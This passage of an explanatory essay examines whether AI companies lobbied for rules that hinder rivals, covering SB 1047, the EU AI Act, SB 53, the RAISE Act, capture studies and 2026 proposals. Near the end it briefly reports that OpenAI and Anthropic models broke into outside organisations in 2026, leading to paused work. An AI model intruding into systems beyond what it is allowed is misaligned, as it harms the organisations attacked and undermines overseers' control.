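LeCun's charge best fits the events of spring 2023. On 16 May, two weeks after the news of Hinton's resignation, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models later that month. OpenAI led the market, so Ng had good reason to be suspicious. Altman said the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold, but a start-up that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have needed a licence.

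Other large companies disagreed. IBM's representative at the same hearing wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and Google told the Commerce Department in June that it would rather have existing agencies share the work than have a new AI regulator do it.

In an October 2023 proposal, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors wrote that governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, though they wanted to spare small, predictable models from bureaucracy. This is the closest events came to what LeCun described, because a market leader was asking for licensing and two independent scientists were telling governments they might need it.

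Congress did not create the licence. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Reporting costs a large company little. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### SB 1047

California's legislature came much closer to a binding law. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. The bill applied to a company that modified someone else's model only if the company spent at least $10 million doing so, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers of covered models would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol, undergo audits and protect employees who reported dangers.

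Hinton and Bengio campaigned for California's AI bill. On 7 August 2024, they and two colleagues called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that it did not require a licence or an agency's permission to train or release a model, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not make developers strictly liable (liable even if they had been careful). They thought only the largest start-ups could afford a model that the bill would cover. Eight days later, Bengio (2024) defended the bill in Fortune against criticism from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), Hinton signed a statement of support with current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Jan Leike, who had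 co-led a safety team at OpenAI.

The employers mostly opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE" on 21 August. A state Assembly committee's analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did, although a member doesn't necessarily share its group's view. Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters.

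| Party | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | Support | A minimum precaution against severe risks |
| OpenAI | Oppose | Federal government should regulate frontier models |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | Would drive AI development from California |
| Meta | Concerns | Would deter innovation |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs, after amendments | Would make companies adopt safety plans and be honest about them |
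| LeCun and Ng | Oppose | Would regulate research and technology instead of uses |
| Over 130 start-up founders | Oppose | Vague wording could "kill California tech" |

The Nation (2024) reported that LeCun asked in June whether the bill would end the Californian technology industry. Ng objected in The Batch that it would hold the builders of large models responsible for what other people did with them. LeCun and Ng, who had accused large companies of seeking regulation, were therefore on the same side as OpenAI and Google, against Hinton and Bengio.

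Anthropic's position is the most useful to critics because a leading company helped write a bill about its own conduct and made it milder. Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they accepted many of its changes. They dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and sharply reduced the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

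The bill might also have given Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required, and it complained in the letter that some companies still had none. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because this saves them further spending and forces competitors to operate at the same level. But under the bill's threshold, the competitors affected would have been other very large developers. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill would affect companies like itself "while largely exempting smaller players".

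The founders' letter, which the start-up incubator Y Combinator also signed, shows that many people running young companies still feared the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill would put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. Transformer noted that both investors owned stakes in OpenAI, so these objections did not come only from outsiders challenging it.

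Start-ups had a better argument about the published models they depend on. A small firm that spent $2 million adapting one of Meta's models would have fallen below the $10 million threshold. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that adapted copies did not cause a catastrophe, which gave it a reason to keep its next model closed. LeCun's fear about open research was therefore reasonable, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though they would have gained if Meta had stopped publishing its models.

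Some of the companies' objections were more specific than others. In late August, an industry coalition still complained in a letter from CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, that the amended bill imposed "untenable liability risks" on developers. OpenAI mostly argued that the federal government should handle the issue. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

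OpenAI named three federal bills it did support: one to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, one to give researchers access to computing resources, and one to fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would require it to do anything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) similarly argued that California's requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. Congress had passed no law imposing comparable requirements.

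The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His reasons fit poorly with the claim that the bill was designed to protect the largest companies. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. A law that covered those too would reach more small developers. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Fixing that would bring the law closer to what LeCun and Ng wanted, since both preferred to regulate uses.

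Most leading AI companies did not seek SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it, though Anthropic cautiously approved of it and Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, said in late August that California should probably pass it. The bill probably would not have burdened the companies' rivals, apart from its indirect effect on open models. The warnings helped it through the legislature, or at least its sponsor, Wiener, thought so, judging by his statement after the veto, which named Hinton and Bengio as supporters and called them the two most cited AI researchers of all time (California State Senate). Hinton and Bengio therefore had the most influence on a bill that most leading companies were trying to stop.

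It is harder to say whether lobbying caused the veto. The companies got the outcome they wanted, but Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Several members of California's delegation to Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also urged him to veto the bill.

### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. In its response that year, Google asked for open-source software to be exempt, and the final law contains such an exemption, with exceptions for risky uses. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, present this as a company using open source's good reputation to gain relief from regulation. Google was also lobbying to protect open-source developers at a time when, by Ng's account of large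 companies, it had reason to burden them.

Lobbying over general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which have many uses, also pushed for weaker rules. In 2022 OpenAI argued to European officials that such models should not automatically count as high-risk. In late 2023 France and Germany, home to the AI start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, tried to replace binding rules on the models with self-regulation. Wei and colleagues report that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. One of their European interviewees described companies trying to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

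The final law places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so a smaller developer could reach it sooner. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork only if they fall below the threshold. A company such as Meta therefore gets no exemption for publishing its most powerful models, which is the kind of burden LeCun opposed.

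The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code after its publication in July 2025. Mistral, which many Europeans had seen as the company most in need of protection from such rules, also signed. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

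LeCun could reasonably point to this list. The closed laboratories accepted a code that Bengio had helped write, while LeCun's employer, Meta, the leading American publisher of open models, rejected it. But signing the code doesn't mean a company sought the law behind it. The Act imposes the duties whether or not a company signs, and several signatories had lobbied to weaken the Act. Mistral also publishes open models and signed the code, so openness alone cannot explain Meta's refusal.

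Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained instead that during the drafting the developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while campaigners had only larger meetings. Unequal access like this is a common way to end up with a weak code. It can happen even with Bengio involved, since a company can press for softer wording whoever chairs the group.

Europe has since relaxed other parts of the law. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending act postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, where AI already causes harm, often through discrimination. The duties on the most powerful models began in 2025. Hanna and Bender had feared that governments would address the dangers of advanced models before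 those of ordinary products, as happened here.

The delay is nevertheless poor evidence that Hinton or Bengio caused the neglect. Industry had asked the Commission to simplify its digital rules, and the Commission defended the delay by saying that it would help competitiveness and that technical standards were late. The same amending act also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which are present harms.

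### State laws after the veto

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li. Their work informed SB 53, a milder California law that he signed in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 does not require the independent audits that SB 1047 would have imposed, and it adds no new rules on liability.

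Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed Europe's code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company that already writes safety plans loses little under SB 53, and the maximum fine of $1 million for a violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Because of its revenue threshold, the law barely affects small competitors, so it is a poor example of a rule against rivals. It is a plausible example of a strict bill giving way to a weak law that leading companies could accept.

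The same thing happened in New York. Hinton and Bengio supported the RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

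The industry's political spending went mostly towards stopping such laws. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, the Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group supporting regulation. The companies plainly want different things, so it is hard to treat "the incumbents" as one party with one plan.

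In August 2025 Illinois addressed a present harm by banning companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional. The ban applies to a two-person start-up as much as to OpenAI, and the start-up may have no other product. In that respect, a law about present harms can protect large firms from small ones more than SB 1047 or SB 53 would, although nobody has accused the Illinois ban's supporters of seeking that.

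One proposal that Hinton and Bengio supported would have suited the companies better than SB 1047. In April 2025 they signed a letter, published by the non-profit Fathom (2025), supporting California's SB 813. Under the version they endorsed, the state's attorney general would accredit private bodies of experts, campaigners and industry leaders to write safety standards. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would receive "certain legal protections under state law".

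Legal protection can be worth much more to a large developer than to a small one. In a hypothetical example, a large company faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 billion judgment, an average cost of $10 million a year. A small firm faces the same chance of a $10 million judgment, an average of $100,000. If certification costs either of them $2 million a year and removes the whole risk, the large company saves $8 million a year by getting certified. The small firm would lose $1.9 million, so it goes without and can still be sued. Fees that rose with a company's size would remove this advantage.

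A reasonable argument for the design is that private experts can update a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. The signatories also wanted the standards to be public. But Wei and colleagues list influence over auditors and standard-setters as one way industry captures policy, and SB 813 would have put industry leaders on the bodies that set the standards. The letter is some evidence that Hinton and Bengio do not always ask for rules the companies dislike.

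### The stronger evidence that companies weaken rules

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews on AI policy in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture and which channels industry was using, and sorted the answers into 15 channels. The four most common were:

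- Agenda-setting, such as steering discussion towards some problems and away from others (15 of 17 interviews).
- Advocacy, including lobbying, private meetings and dinners (13).
- Influence over academics, for example by funding their research (10).
- Control of information that officials need and only companies have (9).

Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those thought it was not happening. One said that developers had not yet made enough money from their products to worry about barriers. The other considered the idea irrelevant because training a model costs billions of dollars, which already keeps most rivals out.

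Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not believe that American AI policy was captured at that point, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had. The paper also reports that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. It adds that companies often supported regulation more in public than in private.

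Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any practice is, and some of the interviewees were simply people the researchers could easily reach. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047, though that fight went the way most of the interviewees would have predicted.

Yew and Judge describe a way of using concern about safety that they call "backburning", after the firefighting practice of deliberately burning land to stop a larger fire. In their account, companies adopt voluntary plans and fund safety tests, then present these as a reason not to pass binding laws. The companies' argument combines two claims that are hard to reconcile: that the tests are rigorous enough to show that a model is safe, and that the science of testing is so young that legislators should wait for it to mature.

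Yew and Judge illustrate the second half with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." The choice is odd because the sentence comes from a list of the bill's benefits. Amodei went on to say that the same immaturity was a reason to push companies to invest in the science, and that SB 1047 would do so. The amendments Anthropic had already obtained are much better evidence for Yew and Judge, because the company had objected to prescriptive state guidance on the grounds that the technology was new.

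A safety test can find a real fault and also help a lobbyist, and Yew and Judge do not claim that such tests are useless or that companies run them in bad faith. Their argument applies most strongly to government bodies such as the British institute, which often does not publish its results, so the public cannot tell whether a company fixed what the testers found.

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that governments' and philanthropists' interest in existential risk ended up strengthening governments' ties with technology companies, and that most of the resulting measures were voluntary and led by industry. The AI data company Scale AI, for example, worked with the American safety institute on testing. This is the most plausible way Hinton and Bengio could have helped the companies. Their warnings persuaded ministers to act quickly on a subject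 few officials understood, and ministers turned to the companies for expertise.

In their 2024 letter on SB 1047, Hinton and Bengio wrote that governments could not "simply rely on companies' voluntary commitments". If a minister hears their warning and still settles for voluntary commitments, the warning has contributed to that outcome, but the minister and the companies' lobbyists bear more of the responsibility.

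The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the negotiations over Europe's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 instances of known patterns of capture. The count shows that journalists described a great deal of corporate influence, but not how often that influence changed a rule. Articles about other events might have given a different picture.

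Tran and colleagues studied a narrower channel, public comments, and found less cause for concern. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI, and extracted the evidence each commenter cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what would be expected if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude only that comments alone are probably not a means of capture. Companies with direct access to officials have less need to persuade them through public comments.

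Some scholars think safety rules are especially easy to capture. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argued in a 2025 article in *AI & Society* that powerful incumbents can exploit these rules for economic or political advantage, and he described the harms and injustices that could follow. Dickinson gives one reason to expect capture, since agencies short of expertise have to rely on the firms they regulate. He would prefer that courts apply general law, such as the duty to take care not to injure others, without involving legislatures.

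The danger is real, but these arguments are about what could happen. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have very rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, and have more often exploited existing rules. The paper argues against a central AI regulator, so the opposite finding would have helped its case. SB 1047 also had more in common with Dickinson's remedy than the bill's critics allowed. Anthropic said the bill's liability provisions clarified existing negligence law, so that a developer with a good safety plan would be in a better position in court.

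### The proposals and promises of 2026

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also backed California bills on auditing AI developers that year. OpenAI was again asking the government to regulate its industry, as Altman had in 2023, so the suspicion that it wanted to hinder competitors should be reconsidered. Whether audits would hinder competitors depends largely on whether they apply only above a size threshold, which legislators have already set in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

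The larger question is whether a national law would override state laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead of the states, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills that states were considering. That July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court. A mandatory national law could still be weaker than New York's or California's. If it also overrode them, the companies would be bound by one law that suited them better instead of several.

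On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

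The accord does not burden rivals, because a company that didn't sign has no new duties. It is also unlikely to be a plot against open-weight developers, since it includes Meta, which publishes open models, and Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone. It does not override any state law.

Lobbyists for the companies could still use the new accord against state bills, as OpenAI used the voluntary safety commitments that the White House obtained from leading laboratories in July 2023. A year later, OpenAI cited those commitments to Wiener among the federal efforts that it said made a California law unnecessary. Hinton and Bengio had used the same commitments in their letter to argue for a law, saying that companies that had already promised to take precautions would lose little if a law required them.

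Hinton's and Bengio's influence on AI policy in 2026 is hard to separate from the effect of that year's security incidents. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work after their models broke into outside organisations. Those incidents gave governments and company heads a more immediate reason to act than the two scientists' warnings in 2023. On 12 September Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit them, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

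Hinton and Bengio published their paper on an intelligence explosion on 28 September, the day before the accord was signed, too late to have shaped it. The accord's external auditor resembles the auditors they proposed, but the companies did not agree to let governments slow or stop dangerous work.
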